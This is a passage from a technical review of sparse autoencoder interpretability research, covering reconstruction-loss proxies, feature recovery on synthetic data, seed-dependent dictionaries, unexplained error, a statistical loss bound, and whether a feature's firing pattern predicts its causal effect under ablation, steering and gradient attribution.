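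A better fit doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily because it has more features to choose from on each token. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the structure of the activations.

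Templeton and colleagues call their training loss a useful proxy because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they have little confidence that it is the best proxy. They want interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour, and the loss doesn't measure that.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Michaud and colleagues show how reconstruction can keep improving while a dictionary learns few new concepts. In their capacity model, concept $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and adds $L_i(n_i)$ to the loss each time, where $n_i$ is the number of features assigned to it. Training divides $N$ features among the concepts to minimise

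$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A sparse autoencoder needs only one feature to represent a simple on-or-off concept, and more don't help, but it can use many to represent a feature manifold, such as the circle for the time of day. When Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of features.

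Their simulation of a dictionary with 100 million features and only 3 million concepts had one such manifold, which was the most common concept. The frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common concept fell as $i^{-1.5}$. If the loss on the manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with $n$ features, adding one more feature there reduces the total loss by about $p_1 \beta n^{-\beta-1}$, while the first feature for concept $i$ reduces it by about $p_i$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the 97-millionth feature on the manifold still reduces the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ times $p_1$. The first feature for the three-millionth concept would reduce it by roughly the same amount, so adding features for new concepts is worthwhile only up to about that point.

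We can't tell from the scaling curve that this has happened. If every concept is a manifold and frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ when $\alpha < \beta$ and as $N^{-\beta}$ when $\beta < \alpha$, and both are straight lines on a log-log plot. Suppose we measure a loss that falls as $N^{-0.05}$. A dictionary with ten times as many features covers ten times as many concepts if $\alpha$ is 0.05, but only five times as many if $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

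Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of this in real dictionaries by checking whether features have near-duplicates, because many features crowded onto a low-dimensional manifold should have almost parallel decoder vectors. In Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, only a small share of features had near-duplicates. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. This makes extreme crowding less likely in these dictionaries, though the check is less sensitive for manifolds with more dimensions, where the same number of features can spread out further. They leave the question open because they know neither the true concept frequencies nor the shapes of real manifolds.

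### A test with known answers

With artificial data, we can count how many of the true directions an autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by combining some of them, 20 on average, with random strengths. They matched the autoencoders' size and sparsity to the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

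They count a direction as recovered if some feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A similarity that high would almost never happen by chance, since the closest of 3,200 random vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

All directions were equally common in one version, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to how unevenly real features fire. The researchers compared TopK and JumpReLU with two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK picks the highest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token separately, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

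| Autoencoder | Frequencies | Variance explained | True directions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Equal | Not given here | 99.9% |
| BatchTopK | Equal | About 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| TopK | Unequal | About 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Unequal | About 71% | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, one of the four designs recovered around five times as many directions as the others. Comparing variance explained alone would not have revealed this, because all four explained about the same share.

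Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Under this distribution, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. So an autoencoder can miss more than half of the true directions with hardly any effect on its average error.

TopK found the directions almost perfectly when frequencies were equal, so the other designs didn't fail for lack of information in the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features per token allows fewer alternative solutions. Their artificial concepts occur independently of each other, unlike real ones, so the exact recovery rates may not carry over to language models. The 71% fit is, however, similar to those reported for real models. In a language model, the group also found that an autoencoder whose decoder vectors had to stay close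 to random starting directions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normally trained one.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a good fit could identify the right dictionary, training twice on the same data should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

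The features of two dictionaries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one and maximises the total similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two runs on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features had no match in any of the other eight.

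Many unmatched features have poor explanations, but some are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation has a detection score of 0.87. The most similar feature in the other run has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on something unrelated. A researcher who had trained only the autoencoder from that other run would have no reason to think the citation feature exists.

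The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoders' design and training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% of features in common. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the loss as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its features had a close match in the larger run. With 5 million tokens, the fit was only modestly worse, but the matches fell to 2%. More data increased the overlap, but the paper's theoretical analysis guarantees that two dictionaries will converge only if all the best solutions share the same features. If several different dictionaries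 fit equally well, more data can't determine which one an autoencoder learns.

The circle shows how such ties arise. Eight features spaced evenly around it can cover it well, and they cover it just as well if we turn them all by the same angle. The paper cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues that finds something similar in real autoencoders. The features that change with the seed carry little information for reconstruction, and they cluster in small groups of dimensions that reappear from run to run. On this view, the autoencoders find the same space but divide it up differently. That would make the differences less of a problem for claims about a group of features, but they remain a problem for treating any one feature as a natural unit of the model.

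### The unexplained remainder

Olah used "dark matter" for features too rare to find. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use the term for everything in the activations that the reconstruction leaves out, whatever the cause. They study this error, $x - \hat{x}$, in existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

A linear map from the activation to the reconstruction error, fitted on 150,000 tokens, predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on 97,000 other tokens, depending on the autoencoder. This suggests that autoencoders systematically fail to learn some parts of the activation space.

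Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. If this continues, larger dictionaries will not remove the nonlinear error, which would help explain why the formula by Gao and colleagues levels off.

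To test whether the nonlinear error consists of features that the dictionary hasn't learned, they trained one new autoencoder on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error. The first left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the second, and explanations of its features predicted firing about 5 percentage points less accurately. Both differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error is harder to break down into features. A slower, more thorough way of choosing which features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

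The part of the activations that the reconstruction misses affects later layers and the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Increasing a dictionary's size may lower its average error but still leave the highest errors on the same kinds of text.

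### Failures on rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something important on only 1 token in 100,000, such as recognising a particular kind of dangerous request. Substituting the reconstruction for the original activations destroys this ability and raises the loss on those tokens by 10, but changes nothing elsewhere. The average loss rises by 0.0001. If the original loss is 2.0 and the zero-ablated loss is 10, the autoencoder still recovers 99.999% of the loss.

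We should also expect failures on rare behaviour, since all four designs missed the rare directions in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. The choice of training text can make these failures worse, as it did for the harmful-request direction in the Qwen experiment by Kissane and colleagues.

A researcher who cares about a specific behaviour should therefore run the substitution test on text where that behaviour occurs and report the result separately. For behaviours nobody has thought to test, the distribution of KL divergence over individual tokens is more informative than its average, because it shows whether a few predictions have changed drastically.

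### A certificate for the average loss

A substitution test on a sample of text could also be misleading by chance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a statistical guarantee that accounts for this. They place an upper bound on $R(M)$, the original model's expected loss on new text, using measurements of the model running on reconstructions:

1. On one set of text, record every feature that fires. These features form the pool.
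2. On $N$ new sequences, measure the loss $\hat{R}_{\text{sub}}$ of the model running on reconstructions that use only features in the pool.
3. On the same sequences, measure the average absolute difference $\hat{\epsilon}$ between the original model's loss and its loss with unrestricted reconstructions.
4. Measure the share $\hat{\eta}$ of sequences that need a feature outside the pool.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

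$$R(M) \le \hat{R}_{\text{sub}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. The last term is a margin for sampling error, and it shrinks as $N$ grows.

The guarantee holds only if the sequences are independent random samples from the same source as the new text, and if the model, autoencoder and pool are all fixed beforehand. The loss must also be unable to become infinite. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ensure this by averaging each of the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, so even a correct prediction made with complete certainty has a loss of about 1 bit.

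For Llama 3 8B, with substitution at layer 30 of 32 and about 5,000 sequences, the bound is made up as follows:

| Part of the bound | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss with pool-restricted reconstructions | 6.21 |
| Difference from the original model's loss | 0.92 |
| Features outside the pool | 0.05 |
| Margin for sampling error | 1.06 |
| Total | 8.24 |

The original model's measured loss was 5.30 bits, and a bound calculated directly from it, without an autoencoder, is 5.59. The bound of 8.24 is looser partly because it counts the damage from reconstruction twice, once in the loss of 6.21 and again in the difference of 0.92. For GPT-2 small, the bound is 9.18 bits with an autoencoder and 7.62 without one. For Gemma 2B, it is 8.34 with an autoencoder and 6.34 without one.

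Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use their bound to test the autoencoder and don't propose it as the best way to estimate the model's loss. The autoencoder passes if the bound is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. For the test, they use a stricter version of the bound that allows for every possible pool of the same size. At layer 30 with 5,000 sequences, this version gives 16.46 bits, so the autoencoder only just passes.

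The results vary greatly between Llama's layers:

| Layer | Loss after substitution (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.17 |

Layers 4 to 16 can't pass, however much data is used. Reconstructions there are less accurate to begin with, and later layers amplify the errors. The researchers also imposed the same type of TopK limit on all the autoencoders, including any trained with a different rule, which may have made some fits worse. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small.

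Layer 20 passes once there are 450,000 sequences, even though the substituted model's most likely next token matches the original's only 36% of the time. Passing is therefore a low standard for judging whether the reconstruction behaves like the model, and the measured loss difference and agreement rate are more informative. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal claim faithfulness only for the model's average predictive loss and make no claim about what individual features mean or cause.

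## Whether predicting when a feature fires reveals what it does

Suppose a feature fires on every token of French text and on nothing else. The explanation "French text" predicts its firing perfectly, on any corpus and against any control. Suppose also that no later layer uses the direction of the feature's decoder vector, so deleting the feature's contribution from the activation changes none of the model's predictions. Perfectly predicting when a feature fires therefore doesn't show that the feature has any effect on the model's output.

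The model could still be good at French without a feature that fires exactly when it is about to continue in French. For example, the activation might have two coordinates that are both 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, with later layers using only the second. A feature that reads and writes only the first coordinate would then predict when the model continues in French without causing it to. An autoencoder would probably merge two coordinates that always match into one feature, but separate features could lower its loss if the coordinates sometimes differed. The training loss doesn't rule out such a feature, because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

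Conversely, a feature can have a consistent effect on the output even when its firing is hard to predict. For example, a feature might always make a closing bracket much more likely, but fire on tokens with nothing in common that anyone can describe, some in code, some in song lyrics and some after dates. Any explanation of when it fires would score close to chance, yet removing the feature would change the output every time it fired. A researcher who kept only the features with high prediction scores would keep the French feature and discard this one.

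### The step from firing to effect

The argument that a good prediction score makes an interpretation faithful can be written out as follows:

1. The explanation predicts when the feature fires on new text.
2. So the explanation correctly describes what the feature responds to.
3. What a feature responds to fixes what it causes in the model.
4. So the explanation correctly describes what the feature causes.

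With good controls, we can infer 2 from 1, at least for text similar to the test passages. Premise 3 fails because whether a feature fires depends on its encoder vector $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, while its effect depends on its decoder vector $d_i$ and on what later layers do with it. If we changed the later layers so that $d_i$ had no effect on their output, the feature would still fire on exactly the same tokens.

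A weaker version of premise 3 is more plausible. What a feature responds to could be good evidence, though not proof, of what it causes. The autoencoder has to reconstruct its input approximately, which ties the two vectors together, and training does little to favor computations that the language model never uses. Researchers have to change features inside the model to find out how good this evidence is.

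### Ablation, steering and gradient attribution

Let $F(h)$ be one of the model's outputs, such as the log-probability of a particular next word, as a function of the activation $h$. Suppose a feature with decoder vector $d$ has activation $z$ on the current token. There are three common ways to measure its effect:

| Method | Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $F(h - z\,d) - F(h)$ | The effect of removing the feature |
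| Steering | $F(h + \varepsilon\,d) - F(h)$ | The effect of adding an amount $\varepsilon$ of its direction |
| Gradient attribution | $-z\,d \cdot \nabla F(h)$ | An estimate of the ablation effect that treats $F$ as a straight line near $h$ |

These methods leave the rest of the activation alone, unlike substitution, which replaces all of it with the reconstruction.

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution takes much less computation, because one forward and one backward pass give the gradient $\nabla F(h)$, which is enough to estimate the effects of all active features. But the estimate can be poor if the model's response is curved. Suppose the output is $4a - a^2$, where $a$ is the feature's activation and is currently 1. Ablation sets $a$ to 0, which lowers the output from 3 to 0. The slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so attribution predicts a drop of only 2.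 Raising $a$ to 1.1 increases the output by 0.19, close to the predicted 0.2. Raising $a$ to 10 brings the output down to −60, while the linear estimate is 21.

Ablation can also mislead. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may change little, even though removing both would change a lot.

### Neuron explanations tested both ways

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons by observation and by intervention. For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of these words and phrases. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday"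 in another. Only 50% of the text on which a neuron activated fit its explanation. The paper calls the 64% precision and the 50% recall because it treats the explanation as the detector. If the neuron is treated as the detector, the two names swap.

The intervention test swaps activations between prompts. For example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" with a neuron's activation replaced by its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and swapped the activations of groups of neurons at once. They chose the groups by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test prompts.

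On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than the neurons whose activations tracked the concept.

This result counts against the explanations, but it doesn't clearly show that premise 3 fails. The explanations were also poor at predicting activation, which could be why they failed to pick out influential neurons. The neurons that did track the concept had strong effects. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the total effect. Activation patterns were therefore informative about the effects of large groups of neurons, although the researchers found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoder features could behave differently, since they are meant to be better units than neurons.

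### Why observation alone can't settle the effect

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones fire when it occurs, and then steer or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that evidence about when features fire doesn't, in general, determine the effect of steering or ablating them.

Their proof constructs another model that looks identical on all the observed text. Let $x_0$ be one of the observed activations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Now add a linear term to the model's response:

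$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_0)$$

If $x$ is an observed activation, then $x - x_0$ is a difference between two observed activations, so the added term is zero. $F$ and $F_\zeta$ therefore give the same output on every observed text, and any correlation computed from those outputs or probe fitted to them is the same for both. An explanation's prediction score is also the same, because it depends only on the text and the feature's activations.

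An intervention can distinguish $F$ from $F_\zeta$. Adding an edit $\Delta$ to the activation changes $F_\zeta$ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$ more than it changes $F$. Unless $\Delta$ is a linear combination of observed differences, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this extra change any real number.

For the French feature, for example, the observed activations $(h_1, h_2)$ are (1, 1) on French text and (0, 0) elsewhere, and the model's tendency to continue in French is 1 and 0 respectively. The response $F = h_2$ fits these observations. So does $h_2 + t(h_1 - h_2)$ for any number $t$, because $h_1 - h_2$ is zero on both kinds of text. But deleting the feature on French text changes the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which changes the output by $-t$. The observations are therefore compatible with no effect, a large effect, or an effect in the opposite direction.

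This result has two limits. First, sufficiently varied text could produce activations that differ in every direction, leaving no perpendicular $\zeta$ to add. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in each group used for evaluation. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which these few activations differed, but that is little evidence about a large corpus. Second, the theorem applies only to observation. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient and find out which response is real.

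Even with plenty of varied text, a probe on a single feature can be wrong about the feature's effect. Let $\rho$ be the change in output that a linear probe implies for an intervention, and $\alpha$ the average gradient attribution. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between them has exactly three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

- The first part, $s$, arises when the response is curved. Suppose the output is 0 for activations below 4 and 1 for activations above 6, and the prompts have activations of 2 and 8. The probe finds a slope of 1/6 between them, but a small change to either activation does nothing.
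- The second, $c$, arises when the feature varies together with something else that the intervention leaves alone, as the two coordinates do in the French example.
- The third, $e$, arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Suppose a feature has activation 2 on half the prompts, where the gradient along its direction is 1, and activation 0 on the other half, where the gradient is −1. The average gradient is zero, which suggests that ablation has no effect on average. The real average effect is −1, because ablation changes only the prompts on which the feature fires.

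### Probes and gradients in four models

To see how much this matters in practice, Guo and colleagues ran eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or language and simple arithmetic, on four models with one autoencoder each. They ablated single features and compared the change in the correct answer's log-probability with two predictions: one from the gradient on that prompt, and one from a linear probe fitted to other prompts. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task:

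| Model | Gradient has right sign | Probe has right sign | Gradient's average error | Probe's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The percentages leave out ablations that had no effect and count a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for any feature that doesn't fire on that token, even if the feature matters earlier in the prompt. The probe can therefore score below 50%, the rate expected from guessing the sign at random, without usually predicting the opposite sign.

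Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to each feature's average over the whole prompt. These probes nearly always imply some change, but the sign of that change still disagreed with the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. Reading only the last token therefore explains part of the probe's poor result but leaves much of it unexplained.

It isn't surprising that the gradient predicts effects better, since it comes from the model's own response to the prompt. The comparison is most useful for measuring how much information about a feature's effects is missing from its activations. For features selected by a statistical measure of importance, the probe's coefficient was typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution. When the researchers steered features by small amounts, the results matched the attribution almost exactly. The match worsened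 with larger steps, and at five times a feature's maximum activation, the attribution was badly off for most features.

A feature's importance rank can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. For example, given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The importance measure selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, though it changed the activation only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both increases well. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd feature again had the larger effect, but raised the probability by less than 0.02.

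The Turkish example is an illustration and shouldn't count as further evidence. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results. Their rule considered only tasks where features chosen by attribution had more effect than those chosen by the importance measure, and only one combination of model and task qualified.

A fairer comparison covers all 28 combinations of model and task with enough selected features. In all 28, sets of features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance measure in 23, but their average advantage over those sets was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The researchers also designed this comparison after they knew the overall results, though before they ran it.

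### The code-error feature

The best-known evidence for the other side comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires when a variable name is misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme. It doesn't fire on the same typo in an English sentence, but does fire on other errors in code, such as dividing by zero. They concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code, and then steered it to see whether it also affects the output:

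| Code in the prompt | Feature's activation set to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | The model invents an error message |
| Contains a bug | −5 times its maximum | The model gives the output that correct code would have produced |
| Contains a bug, with an extra prompt for a new line | −5 times its maximum | The model rewrites the code without the bug |

They note that the last result depends on the details of the prompt.

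These results are evidence of what the feature does, which no test of firing could provide. Templeton and colleagues based their explanation only on texts that make the feature fire, yet it correctly predicted the effects of steering on other texts. If the feature had been inert like the French one, steering wouldn't have changed the output. If it had only promoted words about programming, turning it down probably wouldn't have removed the error message. The same approach worked for a feature that fires on functions that add numbers. When the researchers set it to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

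The researchers also measured effects at natural activation levels. For one prompt, 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', they looked for the features that made the model prefer "sad" to "happy" as the next word. Attribution and ablation both ranked a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness as the top two, which fit the features' explanations. How strongly a feature fired was still an unreliable guide to its importance. Average activation also ranked the feature for wanting to be alone first, but the next two features responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

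Across the case studies, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8. This correlation supports using attribution to find influential features quickly, but it doesn't test the explanations, since neither measure uses them.

One main limit of the steering results is that the researchers picked the features. They found the code-error feature by looking for features that fire on code. We don't know how many features would fail the same test, so the examples show that explanations can match effects, but not how often they do.

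The steered activations were also far outside the natural range. The bridge feature was at ten times its maximum when Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A ReLU feature's activation is never negative, so the autoencoder can't produce −5 times the maximum on any text. Steering this strongly shows what the model does with a large amount of the decoder direction, but a normal amount could have a much smaller effect or a different kind of effect. Ablating the code-error feature on many ordinary bugs would test its usual role more directly.

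### How often the two sides agree

Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare what features respond to with what they promote, using larger samples. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they used its decoder vector to list the 20 tokens that it should promote most as output, and computed two scores:

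- The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list.
- The *output score* measures how much steering the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in late layers tended to have the reverse. In the middle layers, both scores were low.

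Two of their examples resemble the thought experiments. A feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering it moderately had no visible effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent text about hair.

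The hair feature isn't necessarily hard to explain, though. An input score of 0 means only that it fires on different tokens from those it promotes. It might fire predictably on words that come just before "hair", which would make sense in a model that predicts the next word. Low agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is hard to explain than nobody being able to describe when it fires.

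The distinction matters for steering. By using only features with high output scores, Arad and colleagues raised the average score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their replication beat before any filtering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

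The decoder vector is a better guide to output. Liu and Deng's weight-based account treats reading and writing as separate operations. They tested it by ablating features whose decoder vectors promote a coherent set of words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating such a feature changed the model's score for the feature's top word more than ablating a comparison feature did.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared written descriptions of the two sides. Their system uses a language model to describe what makes a feature fire and what it promotes, tests both descriptions, and revises them for up to ten rounds. The input description passes if the feature fires on at least 80% of the texts that should activate it and stays silent on at least 80% of near misses. The output description has to match the tokens that become more likely under intervention. Both descriptions passed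 for 215 of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers then classified how the two were related:

| Relation | Share | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | British forms such as "whilst" |

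For about seven in ten features, a well-tested description of when the feature fires did not describe what it promotes. But the two were usually related. For example, someone who knew that a feature fires on tourism could reasonably guess that it promotes the names of destinations.

The exact shares depend on how "same" is separated from "connected". The researchers did this with a language model's help and reviewed the results themselves. One feature fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted". They counted this as a change of concept, but another reader might see the same concept in both. The share with no connection may also be too low, because the system is designed to look for a connection and revises its descriptions when it doesn't find one.

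The classification is based on which tokens a feature promotes, not on how much the feature affects the model's predictions at its usual strength, so it can't show how many features resemble the French one. Estimating that number would require ablating a random sample of features at their natural activation levels, including features without a good explanation.
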